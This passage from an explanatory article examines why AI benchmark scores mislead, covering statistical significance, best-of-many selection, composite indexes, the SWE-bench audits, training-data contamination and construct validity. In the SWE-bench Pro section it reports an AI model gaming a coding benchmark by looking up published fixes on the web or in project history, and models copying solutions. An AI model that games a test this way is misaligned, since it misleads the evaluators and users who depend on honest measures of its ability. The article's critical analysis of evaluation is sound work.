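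Neither GPQA figure measures how much science Fable 5 knows. The 55.56% mostly reflects how often the filter flagged a question, and the 93.18% is the combined score of two models. Leaving out the flagged questions would isolate Fable 5's own answers, but the remaining questions might be easier or harder than the full set, so every rival would have to be rescored on them too. "Agents' Last Exam", a test of long tasks, reports such a comparison. On the tasks that Fable 5 worked on without Opus 4.8 taking over, it passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Over all tasks, including those where Opus 4.8 took over, Fable 5 passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%.

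The score with the fallback is the most useful one for a chemist choosing a subscription, because it describes what the chemist would get. A company that builds on the API without a fallback should look at the score that counts refusals as failures. Researchers estimating how capable AI has become would want the score of the model without its filters, but only organisations that Anthropic had vetted could use that version, called Mythos 5. Anthropic could also retune the filters at any time, so a score with filters could go out of date even if the model stayed the same.

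*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. That is right for the subjects the filters covered, but the small change in Vals AI's overall index suggests that the filters mattered much less elsewhere.

### Effort, attempts and cost

The effect of the effort setting can itself depend on the harness, as the results from ARC Prize for Astra show (costs are for a whole run, to the nearest $100):

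| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

Raising reasoning effort from medium to max adds 24 points with the standard harness but almost nothing with the adapter. TNW notes that Astra with the adapter scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. This is plausibly because more reasoning per turn makes up for reasoning that the standard harness discards. Comparing two models with the standard harness could therefore give very different results at medium and max effort, while the setting would hardly matter with the adapter.

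Higher effort costs less here because Astra finishes the games in fewer actions and so makes fewer calls to the model. Usually, higher effort costs more. Averaged over 55 games, the best standard run cost about $475 a game and the best adapter run about $342.

Scores also rise with the number of attempts. On SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out the logic of a compiled program without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score would widen the gap from 32 points to 43. OpenAI's table uses single attempts for both models, so that comparison is sound. Even with four attempts, Sol solved far fewer tasks than Astra did with one.

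On other tests, cost changes which model is the better choice. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives Astra 61.2 and Sol 60.9, but according to TNW, Astra costs 75% more per task at maximum effort. A buyer who judges capability only by that index should choose Sol. Readers can see this trade-off when cost is reported beside the score, as ARC Prize does, but not in a table of each model's highest score at any effort.

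### How large a gap has to be

Suppose now that the runs are comparable. Two models each answer 500 items and score near 80%, so each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²) = √(1.8² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.5 points.

A gap has to be about 1.96 times that, or 5 points (25 items out of 500), to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

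The errors usually aren't independent, because both models answer the same items. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard questions, both scores drop, and the difference between them barely changes. Miller therefore recommends pairing, which means comparing the models item by item. Only items that one model solves and the other fails contribute to the difference.

Take a case where model A solves 410 items (82%) and model B solves 395 (79%):

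| | B solves it | B fails it |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 382 | 28 |
| A fails it | 13 | 77 |

Treated as independent samples, the scores differ by 3 points with a standard error of 2.5, which could easily be chance. With pairing, each item gets a difference of +1 (28 items), −1 (13 items) or 0 (459 items). For n items, of which only A solves b and only B solves c, the standard error of the average difference is approximately

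SE(paired) = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(41 − 0.45)/500 ≈ 1.3 points.

The 95% confidence interval now runs from 0.5 to 5.5 points, so A's lead is significant. If the models had agreed less, with 78 items that only A solved and 63 that only B solved, the scores would be the same but the standard error would be about 2.4 points, almost as large as without pairing.

When both scores have the same standard error, pairing multiplies the standard error of the difference by √(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two models' results across items. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the required gap from 5 points to 3.5, and a correlation of 0.75, which is close to the one in the table, reduces it to 2.5.

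The benefit of pairing varies in practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Wang that pairing could make a comparison several times more powerful. Pairing helped less in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), which compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3, and 5 of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly with or without it. The models scored only 24% to 29%, so some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses. One model's luck is unrelated to another's, which would explain the low correlation between their results, and so the smaller benefit from pairing.

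Pairing requires each model's result on each item. Launch tables give only totals, so readers have to use the 5-point threshold even when the threshold for a paired comparison may be half that. A 3-point lead in such a table might well be real, but readers can't confirm that from the table alone.

Clustered items, by contrast, increase the standard error. Suppose the 500 items consist of 100 passages with five questions each. If A handles one passage better than B, it may gain several questions at once, so the 500 differences carry less information than 500 independent differences would. For groups of m questions whose differences have correlation ρ within a group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1.48. The paired standard error in the example rises from 1.3 to 1.9 points, and A's 3-point lead is no longer significant.

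In a paired comparison, the relevant correlation is between the two models' score differences on questions about the same passage, which may be smaller than the correlation between the scores themselves. If both models fail all five questions about a passage, the five differences are zero and do no harm to the comparison. The inflation of the standard error that Miller measured for single scores, up to a factor of three, therefore doesn't necessarily apply to paired comparisons, and an analyst has to compute it from the differences.

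Published error bars often leave out such complications. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also summarises 2026 work by Messing, who found that standard errors in typical evaluations were 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to our two independent scores, the real threshold would be between 8 and 12 points.

Comparing many models also makes it more likely that some difference will appear significant by chance. At a 5% significance level, this happens on average in one of every 20 comparisons of equally good models, and four models already make six pairs. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, four equally good models produced at least one "significant" difference 19% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, and it reduced the rate to about 4%. Applied to the six small models, it left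 only three of the five differences significant. One of those three fell just short of significance under another defensible method, so even a careful ranking can depend on the choice of test.

### The best of many tries

A developer can also produce a lead by testing many versions of a model and announcing the best score. Suppose ten variants would each solve 80% of an unlimited supply of items, and the developer tests each on its own random set of 500. Each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, and the highest of ten independent scores will by chance be, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The developer can therefore expect to announce about 82.8%, even though all ten variants are equally good.

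The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 0.56 standard errors for the best of two to 2.0 for the best of 27 and 2.5 for the best of 100. It is smaller when all the variants answer the same items, because the luck of the item draw then affects them all equally. If the variants share half of the variance, the excess for ten variants drops from 1.54 standard errors to about 1.1. Retesting the winner on fresh items removes the bias, since its earlier luck doesn't affect the new result.

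Real variants differ in quality, so the one with the highest score is often better than the average variant. If the variants' true abilities vary as much as the chance errors in their scores, the highest-scoring of ten will score about 2.2 standard errors above the average variant. On average, half of that advantage is real and half is chance, so the score exaggerates how much better the chosen model is.

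The best-known dispute about this effect concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few large companies could test many private variants there before a release and publish only the result they liked. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4. To show how much ratings could differ by luck, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. A lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of the time.

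They also objected to the uneven distribution of votes, estimating that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Developers can train on this data to fit their models to what Arena voters ask and like. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. This is a reason to check their estimates, but it doesn't affect the statistical argument.

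The Arena's operators replied that their policy on pre-release tests had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants. They said the leaderboard showed only publicly available models, so a developer could not simply advertise the highest score from its private tests. They also argued that variants really differ, so choosing the one people like best is legitimate. They declined to publish scores for unreleased models but said they would change how the site chooses which models to show.

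The reply answers the charge that private testing is useless or dishonest, but only partly answers the charge that it is biased. If the released variant keeps the votes that led its developer to choose it, its rating starts too high. New votes gradually reduce the excess, and counting only votes cast after the choice would remove it. The policy of showing only public models was also hard to enforce. In April 2025, Meta promoted a high Arena rating for an experimental version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released. The operators then tightened their policy and tested the released version, which ranked far lower.

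Selection can happen without a public leaderboard. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 was the best score from several effort settings. It came from High, while Max got 98.6%. That 1.3-point gap is small enough that some of it may be luck, though it is trivial beside the 37-point gap between the harnesses. TNW also reports Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five metrics after the post went live. For instance, Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

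Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call it "benchmaxxing" when developers rerun tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which builds data for training and testing models, told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the settings are still changing. The edits alone don't show which explanation is right. Some of them raised Anthropic's scores, which fits Chen's account better, but most favoured OpenAI. A record of every run and its settings would show why the scores changed, and Chen suggests that companies should say what changed when they revise a figure.

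### Composite indexes

A composite index combines several benchmarks into one number, usually as a weighted average, which reduces chance error. If ten equally weighted tests each have an independent standard error of 2 points, the standard error of their average is 2/√10, or about 0.6 points. A difference between two models is then statistically significant at about 1.8 points on the index, compared with 5.5 on any one test. If someone other than the developer selects the tests, an index also makes it harder for the developer to mislead by choosing favourable ones.

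Errors that affect every test in an index don't average out. If a harness drops one model's reasoning on every test, that model's index score will be too low by the average loss, however many tests the index contains. A large error on a single test shrinks in the average but doesn't disappear. In an index of ten equally weighted tests that included ARC-AGI-3, switching Astra from the standard harness to the adapter would raise its score by 3.7 points. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are only 4.5 points apart on the Artificial Analysis index.

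Averaging also hides differences that a user may care about. Astra and Sol are practically tied on that index because Astra's gains on some tests offset its losses on others. According to TNW, Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge test was 51%, compared with Sol's 92%, and it did better on long office tasks. It did worse on another test of economically valuable work, and on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. A bank choosing a model for its support desk would learn more from the banking test than from the index.

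The weights determine how such gains and losses trade off. In OpenAI's table, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 10 points on AutomationBench and trails it by 7.8 on Humanity's Last Exam. An index of just these two tests would rank Astra first if AutomationBench had more than 44% of the weight, and Fable first if it had less. Whoever sets the weights is deciding how much business workflows matter compared with academic questions, and more testing cannot settle that. Some researchers fit a statistical scale of capability to the results instead of setting the weights by hand, but what such a scale measures is a separate question.

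A test's stated weight in an index can also differ from its effective weight. The six models in OpenAI's table score within 3.4 points of one another on GPQA Diamond, so with a weight of one tenth, that test can separate two of them by at most 0.34 index points. The five models with a Terminal-Bench Science score range from 21.4% to 64.6%, so the same weight could separate two of them by as much as 4.3 points. As tests saturate, an index with equal weights comes to depend mostly on the few tests where models still differ widely.

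Artificial Analysis replaces tests in its index partly for this reason. The day after Astra's launch, it released version 4.2, with harder tasks and more private test sets. Scores from different versions are not comparable. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 at its launch in June, but 62.1 on version 4.1.1 in OpenAI's September table. Comparing the June score with Astra's 61.2 would put Fable 5's lead at 3.7 points instead of 0.9.

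## Faulty test items and answers seen in training

A large score gap between comparable runs does not show that one model is more capable if the answer key is wrong or a model has already seen the solutions. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of bug reports from Python projects, had both problems. OpenAI introduced the benchmark in August 2024, then stopped using it in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation five months later.

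### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Every item comes from a bug that programmers had already fixed in a public project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. The programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works equally well.

OpenAI had tried to exclude such items from the start. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and 500 remained. But in the six months before February 2026, the best score on those 500 rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flawed problems. It audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures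 frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had serious flaws.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, meaning that a solution had to match details of the original fix to pass. One bug report was a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to use type hints when it draws diagrams. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. That name isn't in the bug report, so a model that chooses another one fails with an import error before the tests check what its code does.

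In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked things the problem description left out. One code change in SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in the function `nthroot_mod`. The problem description mentions only one of them, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests because of the other two.

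The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are a common reason for failing. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 82 of the 500, or 16.4%, would be flawed. A model that failed every flawed problem could then score at most 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that. The audit was also likely to miss tests that accept wrong fixes, because those would mostly belong to problems that o3 solved consistently, which OpenAI didn't review.

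### How models recalled the fixes

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which is 6.2 points on a 500-item benchmark. One of them came from Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that Django had added a parameter of this name around version 4.1 or 4.2, a detail from the release notes.

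To look for recall more systematically, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every item. GPT-5 was given the description, the tests and the reference fix, and had 15 turns to find a prompt that made the other model reveal details. One judge model rated the replies, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced a reference fix or exact details of a problem statement for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, prompted with little more than a task's ID, gave the old and new versions of a pattern for checking usernames, along with the correct line numbers. Given only part of a sentence from the description, GPT-5.2 named the right file, the right function and the exact condition that the fix had added.

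The published example for Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker evidence. Opus quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix deleted those lines, so they had been in the public code beforehand. Opus had evidently seen Astropy's code, but it could have known those lines without seeing the fix.

Models can also learn the fixes without seeing the benchmark. Later versions of Django contain the corrected code, so a developer could remove every copy of SWE-bench from a model's training data and still train it on many of the answers.

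OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure during training. The interrogations show exposure, but OpenAI didn't report how many of the 500 items each model could recall. A model that can recite a fix might also have been able to work it out anyway. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are better evidence that exposure raised a score, though GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the required names from a project's usual style.

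### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has longer tasks, 731 of which are public. OpenAI recommended the benchmark partly because models recalled less of it when OpenAI questioned them, and none reproduced a complete fix.

The day after that recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. It found that many of the tests barely checked the feature the task asked for. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation token and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Another task comes from a project in which a bug made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The benchmark copied the project's tests from before the fix, so a model fails if it implements the operator correctly.

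OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. After AI agents investigated each flagged task, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all tasks). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation. The other 445 tasks did not get the same review, so any broken tasks that the filter missed would add to these counts.

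Besides narrow and wide tests, the engineers found misleading instructions and tests that check too little. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the task description specifies one space, but the hidden test accepts only two spaces.

### Where the extra passes come from

The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, even a model that solved every sound task would have got only 70% from them. At least 10.3 points must therefore have come from broken tasks. The minimum depends on which count is right:

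| Estimate | Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Fewest passes on broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 200 | 531 | 56 (7.7 points) |
| OpenAI's rounded 30% | 219 | 512 | 75 (10.3 points) |
| Engineers | 249 | 482 | 105 (14.4 points) |

The real number is probably higher. A model that solved 85% of the sound tasks would get 59.5 points from them, so it would need to pass about two thirds of the broken tasks to reach 80.3%.

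Tests that check too little can explain only part of this result. Incomplete work can pass them, but the agents gave this as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%. Even if the model passed all of these tasks, at least 3.6 percentage points of its score by the agents' count, or 5 by the engineers', would have to come from tasks with a different main fault. The engineers often found several faults in one task, so lenient tests may be somewhat more common than these figures suggest. A model can sometimes pass an overly strict test by guessing the expected name, or it can remember the fix from training. Some tasks labelled broken may also be unfair rather than impossible.

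An agent can also look up the answer during the test. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post by Jain for the coding-tool company Cursor, reports that in most of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, the model had found the published fix on the web or in the project's stored history. When Cursor blocked access to both, the score fell by about 14 points. That drop is much smaller than the share of passes that involved looking up the fix, so Opus could apparently have solved most of those tasks by itself. Cursor has a reason to criticise public benchmarks, because it sells its own coding model and has its own private benchmark, but its model lost even more points than Opus. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models were copying solutions from project histories.

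Another audit allows a rough estimate of how faulty grading distorts scores. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes how Datacurve, the maker of a rival benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random SWE-bench Pro tasks and had a language model judge the results. By that judgement, the benchmark's graders accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. If a model really solves a share t of the tasks, its expected score is then

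0.76t + 0.085(1 − t) = 0.085 + 0.675t

So a perfect model would score about 76%, and a real lead of 10 points would shrink to less than 7. Thirty tasks are too few to estimate the rates precisely. The rates also differ between models, because the graders seldom reject a model that reproduces the original fix.

A broken item that every model fails lowers all scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. The pylint item is worse for comparing models, because it can pass a model that reproduces the name `get_annotation` from its training data and fail one that wrote an equally good function under another name.

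### Wrong answer keys

Tests outside coding also contain errors like these. FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam have errors, which is surprisingly high for an exam written and reviewed by experts. The selection process probably contributed, because the exam's creators first gave each submitted question to leading AI models and kept only those that the models failed.

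Suppose that 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and that the models correctly answer 80% of the rest. Removing the questions that the models appear to get right leaves 190 of the 950 with a correct key. Nearly all of the 50 with a wrong key also remain, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. About 21% of the questions that reach expert reviewers then have a wrong key, up from 5%. The reviewers should remove some of these. OpenAI's choice of problems that models often failed also raised the share of faulty ones, but OpenAI was looking for faults.

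The exam's creators partly replicated FutureHouse's result and started a version that they update regularly. In September 2026 they released a refined subset with 1,000 of the original 2,500 questions. On this subset, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 72.2%.

If a model repeatedly gives the same unusual wrong answers as a faulty answer key, it has probably seen the key. Matching wrong answers aren't good evidence of this when they are popular misconceptions, because the model could have learned those elsewhere.

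### When training on similar material is cheating

The clearest case of contamination is an exact copy of a test item in the training data. A paraphrase is harder to classify. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) calls a training example a semantic duplicate if it is worded differently from a test item but teaches a model everything it needs to solve that item. By contrast, training on many other problems of the same general type is ordinary practice, as it is for a student preparing for an exam.

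They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text of Olmo 3, an open model with published training data, and all of its later, more specialised training data. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming competition site.

The finding that every MBPP item has a duplicate mainly shows how common the benchmark's exercises are. In the example pair that Spiesberger and colleagues give, both items ask for a function that flattens a nested list. Programmers often write this function, and learning to write it means learning a bit of programming. A duplicate gives away much more when the item is an unusual competition problem, where the difficulty lies in finding one clever idea.

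Spiesberger and colleagues tested how such duplicates affect scores by training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by just as much on the other half. Accuracy on a related set of detective stories stayed flat, and training on similar texts that weren't duplicates barely helped. This suggests that the model learned something about MuSR as a whole that didn't carry over to other reasoning, though the detective stories are a poor test of that because Olmo 3 was close to random guessing on them before and after training.

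In a more realistic experiment, duplicates made up only 4 of every 10,000 training examples, and accuracy on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points. That rate comes from benchmarks with duplicates in Olmo's data. The researchers found no duplicates for MuSR, so the experiment shows what leakage of that size could do but doesn't estimate how inflated Olmo's MuSR score is.

Even exact copies of test items in the training data may have little effect on scores. *The Contamination Paradox* reports that Bordt and colleagues (2025) found almost no effect when models trained on very large amounts of text relative to their size, as leading models usually do. Its explanation is that memorising depends on how much a model can store and on how much memorising the test improves its predictions during training. Finding a benchmark in a model's training data is therefore not enough to conclude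 that its score is too high.

### What detection methods miss

Developers usually look for text that appears in both the training data and the test. OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried published filters on the semantic duplicates they had found, no single filter caught more than 6.5%, and all of them together caught 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. Filters can also miss exact copies. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark, was in one of the datasets used to train Olmo 3, although Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data. They have since corrected the error.

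Some developers now check for similar meaning as well as shared text. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This check compares only the questions, so it could miss a training task that contains a test item's answer but not its question. It also doesn't cover what the underlying model had learned before it was trained on those tasks.

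Outsiders usually can't run such a check because they don't have the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that most developers don't publish figures on the overlap either.

Recall probes, like OpenAI's interrogations, need only access to the model, but their results are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites work in which models gave the correct file path for up to 76% of SWE-bench problems. The same models were correct up to 53% of the time for files from outside the benchmark, so much of the 76% may be good guessing rather than memorisation. Probes can also miss contamination, because a model might use what it remembers without being able to recite it on request, or its developer might have trained it not to recite.

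The same paper proposes giving a model one problem in several separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised solution will be identical each time. But a model would also give identical solutions without memorisation if the problem were an easy bug with one natural fix.

Another approach is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 problems modeled on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems from 2021. Several model families did noticeably worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the strongest models of the time lost little or nothing. With about 1,200 items in each set and scores near 90%, a drop has to be at least about 2.4 points to be statistically significant.

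GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, instead altered existing items. Apple researchers turned GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Most models did worse when only the numbers changed, and much worse when the problem included an irrelevant remark. A model that had only memorised the answer to a problem about 12 apples would fail when there were 17. But a drop isn't always due to memorisation, because new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and an irrelevant remark tests whether a model gets distracted. The results of both studies are now dated, as today's leading models are far stronger at mathematics.

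For newer models, the best evidence comes from code. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports lower scores on the benchmark's private set of commercial code than on its public set, and attributes the drop to the models' difficulty with unfamiliar problems. But company code may also be harder to work with. Artificial Analysis later replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index with Datacurve's DeepSWE, a set of newly written tasks. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex then rose from 65 to 76 on the index, overtaking Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, at 73. Because DeepSWE has different tasks and graders and also bans internet access, the reversal doesn't show how much any one of these changes mattered.

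Even a perfectly matched new test can fail to reveal that test items leaked into training. In the MuSR experiment, training on duplicates of half the items raised scores on the other half just as much. That model would probably score just as well on a new test written in MuSR's style, and a researcher comparing the two scores would wrongly conclude that nothing had leaked.

### Practice at the test's type of task

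Even when no test items have leaked, models can also differ in how much they have practised a test's type of task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K, split into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to mention adding question-and-answer material to the main training data. At equal computing power, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

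They then trained every model on the same extra data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing on MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing on GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the remaining difference between older and newer models was small and not statistically significant. As a check, they gave this extra training to only some of the older models. This produced a similar gap, which disappeared after they trained all the models further.

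An experiment with two other multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, suggests that memorised answers were not the main cause. The newer models had no lead on these benchmarks in their standard format, which doesn't use lettered options. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, a lead appeared. Since the questions hadn't changed, the newer models were probably better at answering questions in that format.

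The proposed remedy is to give every model the same practice before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They measured how well two benchmarks' rankings agree with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Without practice, τ averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. With practice, τ averaged 0.76, so they agreed on about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

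This makes rankings more consistent but changes what they measure. A company that plans to train a model further for its own work should care about how good the model becomes after practice. Someone who will use the model as it comes should care about its score without added practice. Whatever practice the developer gave the model is part of the product, so that score isn't wrong just because some of it comes from practice.

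The remedy is also hard to apply to the models that people most want to compare. Evaluators need enough suitable training data and a way to retrain each model, and outsiders usually can't retrain the leading closed models. Zhang and colleagues tested only models with at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by current standards. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for separate training data by using reinforcement learning (training by reward) at test time. This method made rankings on two mathematics benchmarks agree better, but it still requires changing the model.

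### Private and renewed tests

A more practical defence is to keep the items out of the training data. Datacurve's programmers wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch and, according to Epoch AI, never submitted the solutions to the projects. The graders check what the code does, not how it is written, which also deals with the `get_annotation` problem.

Writing tasks by hand is expensive, and small tests have large error bars. If two models score about 70% on 113 tasks with one attempt each, the gap between their scores has to be about 12 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison. DeepSWE runs each task four times, which narrows the error bars only somewhat.

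Other benchmarks add new items regularly. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects programming problems with their dates, so testers can use only those published after a model's training data ends. As Baack and colleagues note, such benchmarks cost more to create, and testers have to rerun older models on the new items before comparing them with newer models. Without those reruns, a lower score may just mean that the new items are harder.

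Keeping a benchmark secret makes its faults harder for outsiders to find. An outsider could audit SWE-bench Pro within a day of OpenAI's recommendation because its tasks and tests were public. If 30% of the tasks in a private benchmark were broken, only its owner could find out, and the owner may have little reason to look. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI disclosed nothing about what the test contains or who had checked it. Secrecy is also incomplete when a model is tested through its developer's own API, because the questions pass through the developer's computers.

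An owner can reduce this problem by publishing a sample of the items and letting independent reviewers inspect the rest under confidentiality. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leakage and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI did not release its verdicts on individual tasks from either SWE-bench audit, so nobody else can use them to compute that second score. The need to keep test items secret doesn't justify withholding the verdicts on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, which anyone can already read.

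## Whether a test measures the capability it is named after

A benchmark with a correct answer key and no leaked solutions can still measure something other than the capability in its name. The degree to which a test measures that capability is called construct validity. In psychology, a construct is a trait, such as openness to experience, that researchers can't observe directly and instead infer from answers to many questions. A language model's reasoning ability is also a construct.

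*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve short word problems, and the metric gives a point when the final answer exactly matches the key. A model that recognises a familiar type of problem and applies a memorised method gets the same point as one that reasons through it.

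### The evidence a mathematics test would need

Psychologists would want several kinds of support before accepting a test of 500 competition problems with numerical answers as evidence of mathematical reasoning.

Content validity means that the items cover every important part of the capability. This test leaves out proofs and may also leave out awkward arithmetic. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on AIME and still fail when the numbers get large. Items can also require skills that aren't part of the capability. A model that has to answer in a strict format, for example, may lose points for formatting rather than mathematics.

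Convergent validity means that a test's scores agree with other measures of the same capability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other.

Discriminant validity means that a test's scores agree less with measures of other capabilities than with measures of the same one. If MATH scores track scores on a history quiz as closely as they track FrontierMath scores, they are not evidence of a specifically mathematical capability. Discriminant validity is hard to show for language models because most benchmark scores rise and fall together.

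A test has criterion validity if its scores correlate with some outcome outside the test. Someone who uses a reasoning score to choose a model for filling in tax forms needs evidence that models with higher scores make fewer mistakes on those forms. That evidence alone would not show that the test measures reasoning. Scores on a history quiz might also predict mistakes on tax forms, because newer models are better at both.

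### Three accounts of what validity is

The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid if the capability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. To defend the mathematics test on this account, researchers would have to identify something in the model that does the reasoning and show that changing it changes the scores. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers this too demanding for now. Research on the internal workings of models has mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks and concepts, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, and nothing comparable for general reasoning.

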